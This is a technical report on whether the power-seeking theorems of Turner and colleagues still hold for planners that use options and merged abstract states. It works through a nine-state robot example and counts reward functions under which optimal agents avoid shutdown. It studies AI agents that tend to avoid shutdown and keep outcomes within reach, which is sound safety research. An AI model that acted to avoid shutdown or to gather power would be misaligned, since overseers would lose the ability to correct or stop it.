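# Do Power-Seeking Theorems Hold for Agents That Plan with Options and Abstract States?

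## The question and the terms it needs

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that maximize reward. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many outcomes within reach and avoid shutdown. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others had earlier suggested that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power to achieve their goals, while critics such as Yann LeCun suspected that this worry came from attributing human drives to machines. Turner and colleagues traced the tendency to the structure of the environment, without assuming that agents have such drives.

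The agent in their proofs chooses one basic action at a time and can distinguish every state of its world. Robot software often works differently. A delivery robot's planner, for example, might choose between "go to the lab" and "return to the dock" and leave the motor commands to a separate controller. Its map might show which room the robot is in, but not where in the room. Does the proof that most goals favour staying switched on still apply to this planner?

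We can't assume that the power-seeking theorems hold for agents that plan with options and abstract states. Roughly, the theorems compare how many outcomes an agent can reach after one choice with how many it can reach after another. Those numbers may change when the agent plans with only a few options and coarse abstract states.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Turner and colleagues start with an MDP that has finitely many states and no reward function, then ask what happens as the rewards vary.

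In their setting, a reward function R assigns one number to each state. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) instead defines reward as a function of the state, the action and the next state. The simpler form matters for the theorems because their main technique is permuting rewards among states.

A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. To compare policies one needs a way to add up rewards over time, and the usual way is a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t. The value of a policy is then

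R(first state) + γ·R(second state) + γ²·R(third state) + …

or the average of such sums where chance plays a part. The same quantity has a second description that the proofs rely on. For each policy and starting state, record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. This list of numbers is the policy's visit distribution, and the policy's value is the visit distribution multiplied entry by entry with the rewards and summed. The list depends on the environment, the policy and the discount rate but not on the reward function, so one can study what an agent is able to do before saying what it wants.

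As γ approaches 1, the agent weights near and distant rewards more equally. In the limit, Turner and colleagues use average reward, the mean reward per step over an endless run. Rewards that the agent collects only in passing don't affect this average, which depends only on where the agent ends up.

A terminal state is one that every action leads straight back to. Turner and colleagues use such states to represent shutdown. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, follow a common convention in which a terminal state ends the episode, which is equivalent to staying there forever at zero reward. In the power-seeking theorems, a terminal state instead keeps giving whatever reward R assigns to it, which may be large. One can read a high reward in an "off" state as a score for the world in which the robot is off. If shutdown always had zero reward, the proofs could not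 move rewards freely among the states, as they need to.

### The nine-state example

A small invented environment is enough to test most of what follows. Its numbers are all derived from the definitions above, not taken from the literature. The robot starts in a corridor, and its moves always succeed.

| State | Reading | Where its actions lead |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | corridor, the start | left to l, right to h |
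| l | dock room | X1 or X2 |
| h | lab entrance | A, B, C or D |
| X1, X2 | off, in one of two charging bays | back to the same state |
| A, B, C, D | working, at one of four benches | back to the same state |

The last six states are all terminal. The labels "off" for X1 and "working" for A are for the reader and have no mathematical meaning. The only difference between going right and going left is that right leads to four terminal states and left leads to two. There are two off states, rather than the more obvious single shutdown state, so that both sides contain states to merge.

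A policy has to settle what the robot does at s0, at l and at h, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 combinations. Only six journeys from s0 result, one for each terminal state, since a robot that goes left never uses its instruction for h. The journey to X1 spends one unit of discounted time in s0, γ units in l and γ²/(1−γ) units in X1. Its value is therefore

R(s0) + γ·R(l) + γ²/(1−γ)·R(X1).

The journey to A has the same form, with h in place of l and A in place of X1. At γ = 0.9 the three weights are 1, 0.9 and 8.1, so the final state counts most, but the earlier states still count. Suppose passing through l gives a reward of 1, resting at A gives 0.2 per step, and every other state gives 0. At γ = 0.9 the journey to A is worth 1.62 and going left is worth 0.9. At γ = 0.5 the journey to A is worth 0.1 and going left is worth 0.5. The order reverses at γ = 5/6. Under average reward, the reward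 at l has no effect, and each journey's value equals the per-step reward of its terminal state.

### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh introduced the framework that most work on multi-step action uses, first in a technical report of April 1998 and then in their journal article the following year. What they call an option has three parts:

- a start set, the states in which the agent may begin it;
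- an internal policy, which selects the primitive actions while it runs;
- a stopping rule, which gives the probability of ending in each state the agent reaches.

Sutton and colleagues give the example of a robot that docks with its charger. The start set contains the states in which the charger is in sight, the internal policy steers the robot towards it, and the option ends when the robot has docked or has lost sight of the charger. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step. Turner and colleagues also write of an agent keeping its "options" open, meaning available futures. Here an option is always a course of action with the three parts above.

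In the nine-state example, the option "go to A" can start at s0 or h. Its internal policy moves right at s0 and to A at h, and the option ends at A. "Dock in X1" works the same way on the left. Terminal states keep giving reward, so the planner also needs a one-step option for staying in place once it arrives.

A planner that may choose only from a fixed set of options, and must let each option run until it stops, faces a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) rather than an ordinary MDP. In an SMDP, actions take varying amounts of time, so one decision may take a single step and the next may take twenty. An SMDP has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. Sutton and colleagues proved that any MDP with a fixed option set defines an SMDP. The states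 are unchanged, and the options are the actions. The ground MDP (the original process, with nothing bundled or merged), together with each option's internal policy and stopping rule, determines the rewards and the joint distribution.

The process is called "semi-Markov" because the Markov property holds when the planner chooses an option but can fail between choices. In the example, the robot at h will go to A or B depending on which option it is carrying out. The state alone does not determine its next move, so the sequence of primitive actions is not Markov. At each choice, the state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of everything up to the next decision, regardless of what happened earlier.

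An option set can also rule out some outcomes. Sutton and colleagues showed this in a grid of four rooms, where eight options took the agent from any cell of a room to one of its two hallways. Planning with only these options found a complete and optimal policy in two rounds of calculation when the goal was in a hallway, but it could never fully solve the task when the goal was in the middle of a room, because the options led only to hallways.

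Even when the goal remains reachable, the best plan over options may be worse than the best plan over actions. In *Hierarchical Optimal Control of MDPs*, McGovern, Precup and colleagues (1998) had an agent cross an open space using seven landmarks, with one option for each. The best route that ran every option to its end took 600 steps. Letting the agent abandon an option early cut this to 474, and the best route in primitive actions took 425. A planner can therefore choose the best plan its options allow and still be suboptimal in the ground MDP. This matters because Turner and colleagues proved their results for policies that are optimal in the ground MDP.

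Sutton and colleagues used discounted reward throughout. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* extends the framework to average reward, where the nine-state example is simplest.

### Blocks

The robot's map of rooms is a state abstraction, which Abel defines as a function φ that sends each ground state to an abstract state. Each abstract state stands for a block, the set of all ground states that φ sends to it. Abel gives the example of a wide, empty hallway with the exit at the far end. The agent's distance along the hall matters for reaching the exit, but its sideways position does not, so φ can drop the sideways coordinate and turn each row of cells into one block.

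The environment still runs on ground states; only the agent's view of it changes. An agent that observes only the block must follow the same rule everywhere inside it. If the agent also plans with a model of the blocks, the model needs a reward for each block. Abel computes this reward with a weighting function, a set of weights that sum to one within each block. For example, if X1 has reward 1, X2 has reward 0, and the two are merged with equal weights into a block called "off", the block's reward is one half, which the robot receives in neither bay.

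Options do not introduce this kind of error. Sutton and colleagues point out that a planner with correct models of its options is guaranteed to achieve the value it planned for, even if a larger set of options would have allowed a higher value. Planning methods that merge states generally lack that guarantee, even when their models are correct.

### Three changes that often arrive together

Neither bundling nor merging requires the other, but they are easy to confuse because a good planner often does both. Abel describes a hiker returning to camp whose mental map contains a few regions and a bridge, and whose possible moves are the arrows between them. He notes that some accounts define an abstract action as a behaviour that carries the agent from one abstract state to another. McGovern and colleagues, however, stress that they do not merge states and alter only how long actions last.

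Their reconnaissance-plane problem shows how bundling can be mistaken for merging. The full problem had billions of combinations of state and action. With one option for flying to each site, the planner had to solve a problem of only 874,800 elements. The problem was smaller because the planner made decisions only at the sites, but the points along the way remained distinct states that the plane flew through. In the nine-state example, a planner with the options "go to A" and "dock in X1" likewise makes no decision at h or l, but both states keep their own rewards, and those rewards still count under discounting.

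The third change is for the planner to give the controller a subgoal, which is a state or block to reach. Subgoals are closely related to options. In *Theoretical Results on Reinforcement Learning with Temporally Abstract Options*, Precup, Sutton and Singh write that the most useful case in practice is probably stopping at a critical state, often one that people think of as a subgoal. Sutton and colleagues also use subgoals to train options. They assign a value to ending in each of certain states, then look for the internal policy that maximizes the reward earned along the way plus the value of the state where it stops.

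An option specifies how the agent acts, whereas a subgoal specifies only what it should reach. An option that runs for ten steps and then stops has no subgoal. A planner that chooses bench D as a subgoal does not specify any primitive actions, so the outcome depends on the controller. If the controller has never learned the way to D, the agent may end up at B instead. When the subgoal is a block, such as "working", the controller also chooses which of the four benches to reach, and the planner's reward function may not affect that choice.

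The delivery robot differs from the agent in the theorems in three ways, and each could affect the count differently. If its engineers supply only "dock in X1", "dock in X2" and "go to A", the planner can reach two off states but only one working state, even though the building still has four benches and two charging bays. If they merge the two bays into one block and the four benches into another, a planner that uses only the blocks has one off outcome and one working outcome.

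### Published results and derivations

Turner and colleagues have published proofs of their theorems for optimal policies in finite MDPs. Some of the theorems hold at every discount rate but require a strict symmetry in the environment, while others hold for average reward and apply much more widely. In these theorems, "most" means that among all the ways of distributing the same rewards across the states, at least as many favour the choice in question as oppose it. This count does not estimate which rewards designers are likely to specify, and Turner and colleagues point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Published work also shows that an MDP with a fixed option set is equivalent to an SMDP, and Abel has published results on which mergers of states preserve good behaviour.

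No published theorem appears to combine these lines of work by counting reward functions for a planner that chooses options or works with blocks. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise, but they leave suboptimal policies and partially observable environments, in which the agent cannot see the full state, to future work. Restricting the option set generally leads to suboptimal policies, and mapping states to blocks leads to something close to partial observability. This report's statements about how the theorems apply to options, blocks or subgoals are therefore derived from the published results. They are marked as derivations where they occur, and no reviewer has checked them.

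## How the power-seeking theorems are proved

Turner and colleagues published the theorems in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The proofs pair reward functions with each other. Swapping the rewards of certain states turns any reward function that favors the smaller set of outcomes into one that favors the larger set. If each reward function that favors the smaller set has its own partner that favors the larger set, then at least as many reward functions favor the larger set.

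### The visit distributions that matter

A policy's value is the dot product of its visit distribution and the reward vector. The robot has six journeys from s0, two to the left and four to the right, so the highest value it can achieve under a given reward function is the largest of six dot products.

In richer environments many visit distributions can never be the sole winner. Suppose for a moment that benches A and B were not terminal, and that a robot at A could stay, move to B and stay there, or shuttle between the two forever. If A has the higher reward, staying at A beats shuttling. If B has the higher reward, moving there and staying beats shuttling. If they are equal, all three plans tie. Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution f non-dominated if there is some reward vector r and some discount rate γ strictly between 0 and 1 at which

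f(γ)·r > f′(γ)·r for every other visit distribution f′ from the same state.

Shuttling fails this test, so it is dominated. Deleting dominated visit distributions doesn't lower the best achievable value for any choice of rewards. The nine-state example has no dominated visit distributions, because if any one terminal state has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the path to that terminal state has a higher value than the other five.

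The definition asks only for *some* discount rate, but it makes no difference which one. Turner and colleagues show how to take a reward function R with discount rate γ and build a new one, R′, that has exactly the same optimal policies at another rate γ*. If V(s) is the optimal value of state s under R at rate γ, the recipe is

R′(s) = V(s) − γ*·(the highest expected V that one action from s can give).

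A visit distribution that is uniquely best at one discount rate is therefore uniquely best at any other rate for some reward function, so which visit distributions are non-dominated depends only on the environment. But R′ need not be a reshuffled version of R, so the share of reward functions that favour each action can still change with the discount rate.

### The formal definition of "most"

A permutation σ reassigns rewards among states, and the orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that such reassignments can produce. In the nine-state example, a reward function that gives every state a different reward has an orbit of 9! = 362,880 members. A function that gives one state a reward of 1 and the rest 0 has an orbit of nine, because the reassigned functions differ only in which state gets the 1.

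Turner and colleagues define "most" for probability distributions over reward functions, which also have orbits. Let p(𝒟) and q(𝒟) be two quantities that depend on a distribution 𝒟, such as the probability that going right is optimal and the probability that going left is optimal. Then p ≥ q holds for most distributions when, for *every* 𝒟,

(number of 𝒟′ in the orbit of 𝒟 with p(𝒟′) > q(𝒟′)) ≥ (number with p(𝒟′) < q(𝒟′)).

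If the reward function is known, 𝒟 puts all its probability on that function, and both probabilities are either 0 or 1. The inequality then compares the number of reward functions in the orbit for which right is optimal and left is not with the number for which left is optimal and right is not. At the other extreme, 𝒟 might draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution. Permuting the states leaves such a 𝒟 unchanged, so its orbit has one member, and the definition reduces to the claim that right is at least as likely to be optimal as left.

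The definition has to be satisfied in every orbit, even for an unusual set of rewards. But an even split satisfies it, and so does an orbit in which everything ties, such as that of a constant reward function. Turner and colleagues therefore add a second clause to each result, which gives a condition under which the reverse claim fails. When that condition is met, at least one distribution has an orbit with strictly more members on the larger side. The count also gives every member of an orbit equal weight, and it is disputable whether that is a good guide to real goals.

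Under discounting, in the nine-member orbit with a single reward of 1, right is the only optimal choice in five cases and left in three. Right is optimal when the reward is at h, A, B, C or D, and left when it is at l, X1 or X2. The two tie when the reward is at s0, because the robot has already collected it.

### The swap

Let σ swap l with h, X1 with A, and X2 with B, and fix s0, C and D. Applying σ to the visit distribution of the journey to X1 moves the weight of γ at l to h and the weight of γ²/(1−γ) at X1 to A, which gives the visit distribution of the journey to A. In the same way, σ turns the journey to X2 into the journey to B. The set of visit distributions for going right therefore contains a copy of the set for going left, plus the distributions for the journeys to C and D.

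We then apply the same swap to the rewards. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the rewards are 0.5 at l, 1 at X1, 0.2 at A and 0 elsewhere. The best journey on the left is worth 0.9 × 0.5 + 8.1 × 1 = 8.55, and the best on the right is worth 8.1 × 0.2 = 1.62. After the swap, the rewards are 0.5 at h, 1 at A and 0.2 at X1, so the best journey on the right is worth 8.55 and the best on the left is worth 1.62.

This works for every reward function that favours left, not only for convenient ones. If you permute both vectors in a dot product in the same way, the product doesn't change, because the same pairs of numbers still meet. Write V_left(R) for the value of the best journey on the left under R, V_right(R) for the best on the right, and σR for the swapped reward function. If left is strictly better under R, then

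V_left(σR) ≤ V_right(R) < V_left(R) ≤ V_right(σR).

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours left. The first holds because the two left-hand journeys are now worth what the journeys to A and B were worth before the swap. Those were two of the four journeys on the right, so neither was worth more than V_right(R). The last holds because the journeys to A and B are now worth what the journeys to X1 and X2 were worth before. The robot can still choose either of them by going right, and C or D might be better. Together, the three inequalities show that σR favours right.

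Applying σ twice restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can never have the same partner. Within an orbit, each reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. The proof doesn't require solving for the optimal policy of any reward function. For distributions over reward functions, Turner and colleagues use the same chain of inequalities with probabilities of being optimal in place of values.

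The chain also shows why Turner and colleagues define a copy through pairwise swaps. The first inequality uses the permutation backwards, and the last uses it forwards, from the smaller set into the larger. A swap is the same in both directions, but a permutation that moved states around a longer loop might, when reversed, send the smaller set somewhere outside the larger one.

### Proposition 6.9

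The general result about single actions is Proposition 6.9 of the paper. Take a state s and two actions there, a and a′. Let F_a be the set of visit distributions from s for policies that take a at s, and define F_a′ in the same way for a′. Suppose that F_a contains a copy of F_a′. Turner and colleagues then prove two conclusions, each with a condition of its own, and both hold at every discount rate from 0 to 1:

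- If the agent cannot come back to s after taking a′, then for most reward functions a leads to at least as much POWER as a′. (POWER is a state's normalised optimal value averaged over many reward functions, and an action that leads to more of it isn't always the optimal one.)
- If the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions at s, or an action with identical effects, then most reward functions favour a over a′ as the optimal action.

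If F_a also contains a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, the reverse claims fail at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

The no-return condition is there because POWER depends on everything the agent could do from its next state. If the robot could go left, return to the corridor and then go right, some futures available from the dock room would be missing from F_left, because every policy in F_left goes left whenever the robot is at s0.

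The nine-state example meets both conditions. After going left, the robot can reach only l, X1 and X2, so it never returns to s0. It can enter either side only by going left or right at s0. (The formal model gives every state the same number of actions. Because h has four, s0 has two spare actions that duplicate left or right, so the condition allows for actions with identical effects.) The journeys to C and D are left over and non-dominated, so the reverse claims also fail.

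The result can fail without the ban on other routes. As a derived example, suppose we add four doors that lead straight from s0 to the four benches. Going right still contains a copy of going left. But if the only reward is at A, the door gets the robot there one step sooner, so walking through h is no longer optimal. In the nine-member orbit with a single 1, left is now the only optimal action in three cases, and right in one, when the reward is at h. The robot still ends up working in four of the nine cases, but it gets there by actions other than "right". Without the ban, a swap can change the value of a third action, and that can change which action is optimal.

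Matching the two sides exactly is harder. If the robot has to cross one more corridor cell, c, on its way to h, the visit distribution for A has four non-zero entries, while the one for X1 still has three. No permutation can turn one into the other, so Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply. The conclusion can also fail, as it does for the orbit of a reward function with a penalty of −1 at one state and 0 everywhere else. Going left avoids a penalty at c or h, and going right avoids one at l. In the other cases the two sides tie, because the robot can't avoid a penalty at s0 and can always pick another terminal state. By this derivation left wins 2 to 1 at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the route right has one more state where the penalty can fall. This happens even though right still leads to four terminal states and left to two.

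Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that Proposition 6.9 needs as hard to satisfy, but they give a household example where the proposition is suggestive. A robot crosses a room that contains a vase. Breaking the vase immediately strictly reduces what the robot can do later, so optimal policies tend to avoid doing so.

### Average reward and recurrent distributions

The extra corridor cell stops mattering if only the long run counts. To isolate the long run, Turner and colleagues multiply a visit distribution by 1−γ and let γ approach 1. The result, which they call a recurrent state distribution, is the share of time the agent spends in each state over an endless run.

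For the journey to X1, the weights on s0, l and X1 become 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 they are 0.01, 0.0099 and 0.9801, and as γ approaches 1 they approach 0, 0 and 1. The nine-state example therefore has six recurrent distributions from s0, each with all its weight on one terminal state. An agent that alternated forever between two states would have a recurrent distribution with weight one half on each. The average reward of a policy is the dot product of its recurrent distribution with the rewards, so the swap argument can be repeated with these simpler vectors.

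Theorem 6.13 applies to an agent that maximizes average reward. Let W and U be two sets of recurrent distributions that the agent can bring about from state s. Suppose that W contains a copy of U, and that no non-dominated recurrent distribution outside W and U gives weight to a state used in either set. Then most reward functions favour ending up in W over ending up in U. If W also contains a non-dominated distribution outside the copy of U, the reverse claim fails.

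The requirement that the remaining distributions use separate states serves the same purpose as the ban on other routes in Proposition 6.9. If a faulty lift left the robot at bench A half the time and in a new terminal state the other half, moving A's reward would change the value of taking the lift, and comparing W and U would no longer be enough.

In the nine-state example, let W be the four recurrent distributions for the benches and U the two for the charging bays. The swap only has to exchange X1 with A and X2 with B, since l and h no longer appear in the vectors. No other distributions remain, so the theorem applies. It also applies with the extra cell c, or with a corridor a hundred cells long.

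The orbit of a reward function with nine different rewards has 362,880 members. Under average reward, the robot goes to whichever terminal state has the highest reward. Each of the six terminal states is best in 60,480 members, so one of the four benches is best in 241,920 and one of the two charging bays in 120,960, a ratio of 2 to 1.

The theorem alone shows only that at least as many members favour right as favour left, which does not establish that ratio. Turner and colleagues leave open whether the tendency would be stronger in an environment where the theorem held for a million different swaps than in one where it held for a single swap. The answer can be derived for the nine-state example, where the bays can be copied into the benches in two ways, one using A and B and the other using C and D. If a reward function gives every state a different reward and makes a charging bay best,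 one swap gives a partner in which A or B is best, and the other gives a partner in which C or D is best. The two partners must differ, so every member that favours left has two partners of its own that favour right.

Under discounting this argument fails, because the swap must also exchange the rewards of l and h. A large reward that moves from l to h raises the value of all four benches, so after either swap the best journey might end at C, and the two partners may coincide. This is why the orbit with a single 1 can split 5 to 3. When γ is close to 0, the best choice depends almost entirely on the reward of the next state, and an orbit with nine different rewards splits evenly between left and right. Turner and colleagues make the same observation about independently drawn rewards at γ = 0.

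### Shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single chosen state that the agent can be sure of reaching and can then stay in forever. If there is at least one other such state, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than the chosen state, again under average reward. If there are at least two others, the reverse claim fails.

On its own this has little to do with shutdown. In the nine-state example, X1 and bench A are each best in one case out of six, and the corollary applies equally to both. The corollary also does not settle whether the agent passes through the chosen state. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay at that exact spot, but they may well cross it on the way to somewhere else.

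Shutdown is different because an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter one. If most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere, then most also favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. They keep the game's rules but discard its score, and they treat being caught by a ghost as a terminal state that shows the final screen. In the position they consider, going left leads to immediate death, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible recurrent distributions. For most reward functions, therefore, an average-optimal player does not go left, even though most of those reward functions look nothing like the real score.

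The corollary deals with one shutdown state at a time, so a building with two charging bays requires the full theorem. The result then depends on how many distinct terminal states the model puts on each side, whatever their labels. If the building has five bays and the same four benches, most reward functions favour docking, by 5 to 4 when the rewards are all different.

Theorem 6.13 shows where an average-optimal agent tends to end up, but that doesn't always determine what it does first. It does at s0, because left and right lead to separate terminal states. If a passage led from l to the lab, a robot bound for bench A could go either way. Turner and colleagues think forks like the one at s0 are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible. They also expect the theorem to apply to many environments with a regular layout. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar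 rooms, its recurrent distributions fall into three similar groups, one for each room.

### Where the proofs stop

The theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable MDPs. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies, even superhuman ones, are rarely optimal. They do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They also conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

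They also name irregular randomness in the environment as an obstacle. A small derived example shows how little of it is needed. Suppose a robot heading for a bench arrives there 97% of the time and ends up at each of the other three benches 1% of the time, while docking always works. Each recurrent distribution on the right then spreads its weight over four states. Those on the left still have all their weight on one, so no permutation matches them and Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. The orbit of a reward function that is 0 at one state and 1 everywhere else shows the effect. If the 0 is at a bench, the robot can't average more than 0.99 by going right, because it ends up at that bench at least 1% of the time, while docking gives it 1. If the 0 is anywhere else, the two sides tie. Left is therefore better for four reward functions in this orbit and right for none, even though the robot still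 has more places to go on the right.

### What the argument needs

Turner and colleagues prove the core of the result as a lemma about finite sets of vectors, which doesn't involve states, actions or time. Let C be the set of all available vectors, and let A and B be subsets of C. Suppose some swap turns A into a copy that lies inside B. Suppose also that if we remove from C the members of B outside this copy, the same swap only rearranges the vectors that remain. Then for most reward vectors, B is at least as likely as A to contain a vector whose dot product with the reward is highest. Turner and colleagues apply the lemma to Markov decision processes by using visit distributions or recurrent distributions as the vectors.

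The argument needs a finite set of vectors, a value for each vector that is linear in the rewards, and a permutation that maps one subset into another and leaves the remaining alternatives unchanged. The agent must also choose a vector with the highest value. None of these conditions requires the agent to act one primitive step at a time. It follows that the same proof covers a planner that uses a fixed set of options, or a map that merges states into blocks, if its possible plans form such a set and such a permutation still exists. Whether these two conditions hold depends on which options the engineers supply and which states they merge.

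## Choosing among options while every state is kept distinct

Suppose the delivery robot can still tell all nine states apart, but its planner may choose only whole options and must let each one run until it stops. The environment and the possible rewards stay the same, so if fewer reward functions now favour staying on, the options must be the cause. To isolate their effect, assume that every option works reliably and that the planner discounts each primitive step, however long the option. Results below without a named source are derivations from the published theorems.

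### From a plan over options to a visit distribution

A policy over options picks a new option whenever the previous one stops. Its choices determine every primitive action the robot takes, and Sutton and colleagues call the resulting rule the flat policy. In a 1998 conference paper, Sutton, Singh and colleagues define the value of a policy over options as the value of its flat policy. The planner's value is therefore still a visit distribution multiplied by the rewards, and that distribution includes the states an option passes through.

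The flat policy may depend on history, unlike the policies in the power-seeking theorems. Suppose the robot can step back from h to s0, and its engineers supply the option "inspect the lab, then dock in X1". The robot then turns right on its first visit to s0 and left on its second, which no policy that assigns one action to each state can do. The visit distribution is 1 + γ² at s0, γ at h, γ³ at l and γ⁴/(1−γ) at X1.

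That vector is still a weighted average of the vectors for two ordinary policies. One policy walks between s0 and h forever, and the other goes straight to X1. Their weights are 1 − γ² and γ², or 0.19 and 0.81 at γ = 0.9. Whatever the rewards, the value of inspecting and then docking is therefore 0.19 times the first policy's value plus 0.81 times the second's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two.

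The same is true of every policy over options. The set of all weighted averages of some vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, is their convex hull, and the visit distribution of any policy over options lies in the convex hull of the ground visit distributions. The proof starts from a theorem of Precup and colleagues. If V* is the optimal value in the ground MDP, then for every option o and every state s where it can start,

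(expected discounted reward while o runs) + (expected discounted V* where o stops) ≤ V*(s).

Running an option and then behaving optimally is never worth more than behaving optimally from the start. Applying this inequality at each decision in turn shows that no policy over options is worth more than V*. If some policy over options had a visit distribution f outside the hull, a hyperplane would separate f from the finitely many ground visit distributions. Some reward vector would then give f a higher value than every ground policy, which contradicts the V* bound. Letting γ approach 1 extends the result to recurrent distributions.

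Options therefore can't give the planner anything better than the ground agent's best visit distributions. But they can leave out some of those distributions, and the best one left may then be a mediocre one from the interior of the hull.

The swap argument also needs a finite set of vectors. Precup and colleagues proved that if every state has at least one available option, some deterministic policy over options achieves the highest value the option set allows. With finitely many states and options, there are finitely many deterministic policies over options, which we can call plans. We can therefore apply the swap argument to the visit distributions of the plans instead of those of the ground policies.

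### Proposition 6.9 for options

Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. The obvious translation compares two options, but it's more useful to compare two groups of options, for a reason that the nine-state example will make clear. Let G and G′ be groups of options that can start at s, and let F_G and F_G′ be the visit distributions from s of the plans that begin with an option in each group. We need two conditions:

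- **Copy.** Some swap σ that leaves s in place turns F_G′ into a subset of F_G.
- **Separation.** Apart from s, no plan that begins outside both groups ever visits a state that plans from G or G′ can visit, even in passing.

Then most reward functions favour G over G′. The reverse claim fails if F_G also contains a visit distribution outside the copy that is uniquely best among all plans for some reward vector. Whether such a distribution exists must be checked at the planner's own discount rate, because the method for carrying non-dominated distributions from one rate to another relied on primitive actions.

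The earlier chain of inequalities also holds with G in place of right and G′ in place of left. Let V_G(R), V_G′(R) and V_rest(R) be the best values under R of plans that begin in G, in G′ and elsewhere. If R makes it optimal to begin in G′ and not in G, then V_G(σR) is at least V_G′(R) and greater than V_G′(σR).

We must also check that no other option overtakes G after the swap. The swap only needs to move states that plans from G and G′ visit. The separation condition keeps the other plans out of those states, so V_rest(σR) = V_rest(R). This value is at most V_G′(R), and hence at most V_G(σR), so under σR it is optimal to begin in G and not in G′.

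The states along the way matter. Suppose the planner has six options, one for each terminal state, and we compare only "go to A" with "dock in X1". Swapping l with h and X1 with A turns each journey into the other. This symmetry does not guarantee an even contest, because "go to B", "go to C" and "go to D" also pass through h, which violates the separation condition.

The conclusion fails too. Let the rewards be the numbers 1 to 9 in some order and let γ = 0.1. The discount is so steep that the best direction for the robot depends only on the rewards at h and l, and the rewards at the terminal states affect only where it should end up on that side. Going right is optimal in half of the 362,880 members of the orbit, and A is the best of the four benches in a quarter of those. Going left is optimal in the other half, and X1 is the better of the two bays in half of those. So "dock in X1" is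 optimal in 90,720 members and "go to A" in only 45,360.

Grouping the options solves this problem. If G contains the four bench options and G′ the two docking options, every option is in a group and separation holds automatically. Swapping l with h, X1 with A and X2 with B then works at every discount rate. In the ground MDP, the single action "right" already covered all four benches, so this grouping was implicit in the original proposition.

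The copy condition can fail even when the environment has the symmetry it needs. Suppose the robot can move between benches A and B, as in the earlier variation where neither was terminal, and the planner has only two options: "patrol A and B", which alternates between them forever, and "dock in X1". Patrolling is dominated in the ground MDP, but this planner can't stay at one bench, so patrolling may be its best plan.

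Under average reward, patrolling puts weight one half on each of two states and docking puts weight 1 on one state, so no permutation of the states turns one into the other. In the orbit where one state has reward 1 and the rest have 0, patrolling does better in two of the three cases. In the orbit where one state has reward 0 and the rest have 1, docking does better in two of the three. Neither option is therefore better for most reward functions in both orbits.

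These conditions cover only which option is optimal. The other half of Proposition 6.9 concerns POWER, which also depends on whether one averages over everything the robot could do or only what its options allow.

### Three option sets

Under average reward, choosing a plan in the nine-state example amounts to choosing a terminal state. When all nine rewards differ, each terminal state the planner can reach is equally likely to be the best, so the split depends on how many benches and how many bays it can reach.

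| Options available at s0 | Members favouring a bench | Members favouring a bay |
|---|---|---|
| one for each of the six terminal states | 241,920 | 120,960 |
| X1, X2 and A only | 120,960 | 241,920 |
| X1, X2 and A, plus all primitive actions | 241,920 | 120,960 |
| X1 and all four benches | 290,304 | 72,576 |
| the four benches only | 362,880 | 0 |

With six options the planner has exactly the ground agent's recurrent distributions, and the ratio stays at 2 to 1. A later theorem extends this to every orbit, including those where some rewards are equal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that several swaps can guarantee a stronger tendency than one. If each of n permutations reverses every choice of the smaller set, and no two of them ever produce the same partner, then at least n times as many members of each orbit favour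 the larger set as favour the smaller one.

Their small example is a version of Pac-Man with one deadly outcome and two fruits. Any utility function that ranks death highest has two partners, each of which gives death's utility to a different fruit. In the nine-state example, the two swaps described earlier still give different partners when some rewards are equal, because a reward function counts as favouring the bays only if a bay strictly beats every bench. So at least twice as many reward functions favour the benches as the bays in every orbit, except those where the planner is always indifferent. In the orbit with two rewards of 1 and seven of 0, for example, 18 members favour the benches and 7 favour the bays.

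If we remove the options "go to B", "go to C" and "go to D", the two bays contain a copy of the one remaining bench, with a bay left over, so the same theorem applies with the sides exchanged. There are two swaps, A with X1 and A with X2, so docking wins by at least 2 to 1 in every orbit that isn't all ties. The building hasn't changed, so the theorem about optimal policies in the ground MDP is still true, but it no longer describes what this planner will do.

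The effect also occurs for reward functions that give the ground agent a clear preference. In a third of the orbit with nine different rewards (120,960 members), the best terminal state is a bench, but some bay has a higher reward than A. For those reward functions, the ground agent works and the planner docks. The reverse never happens with this option set, because when the best terminal state is a bay, the planner can reach it.

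Missing options can also strengthen the tendency to stay on. If the engineers supply options for all four benches but only one bay, the count favors benches 4 to 1. If they supply no docking option, the planner stays on under every reward function because it can't do anything else. The count is then as lopsided as possible, but that would be a poor reason to describe the robot as resisting shutdown.

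### Adding the primitive actions

The third row of the table adds every primitive action, as a one-step option, to the reduced set of X1, X2 and A. This restores the ground result for each reward function individually. With these options, the planner can follow any ground policy, so it can do at least as well as the ground agent. By the inequality of Precup and colleagues, it can't do better. Its optimal value therefore equals the ground optimum at every state under any reward function.

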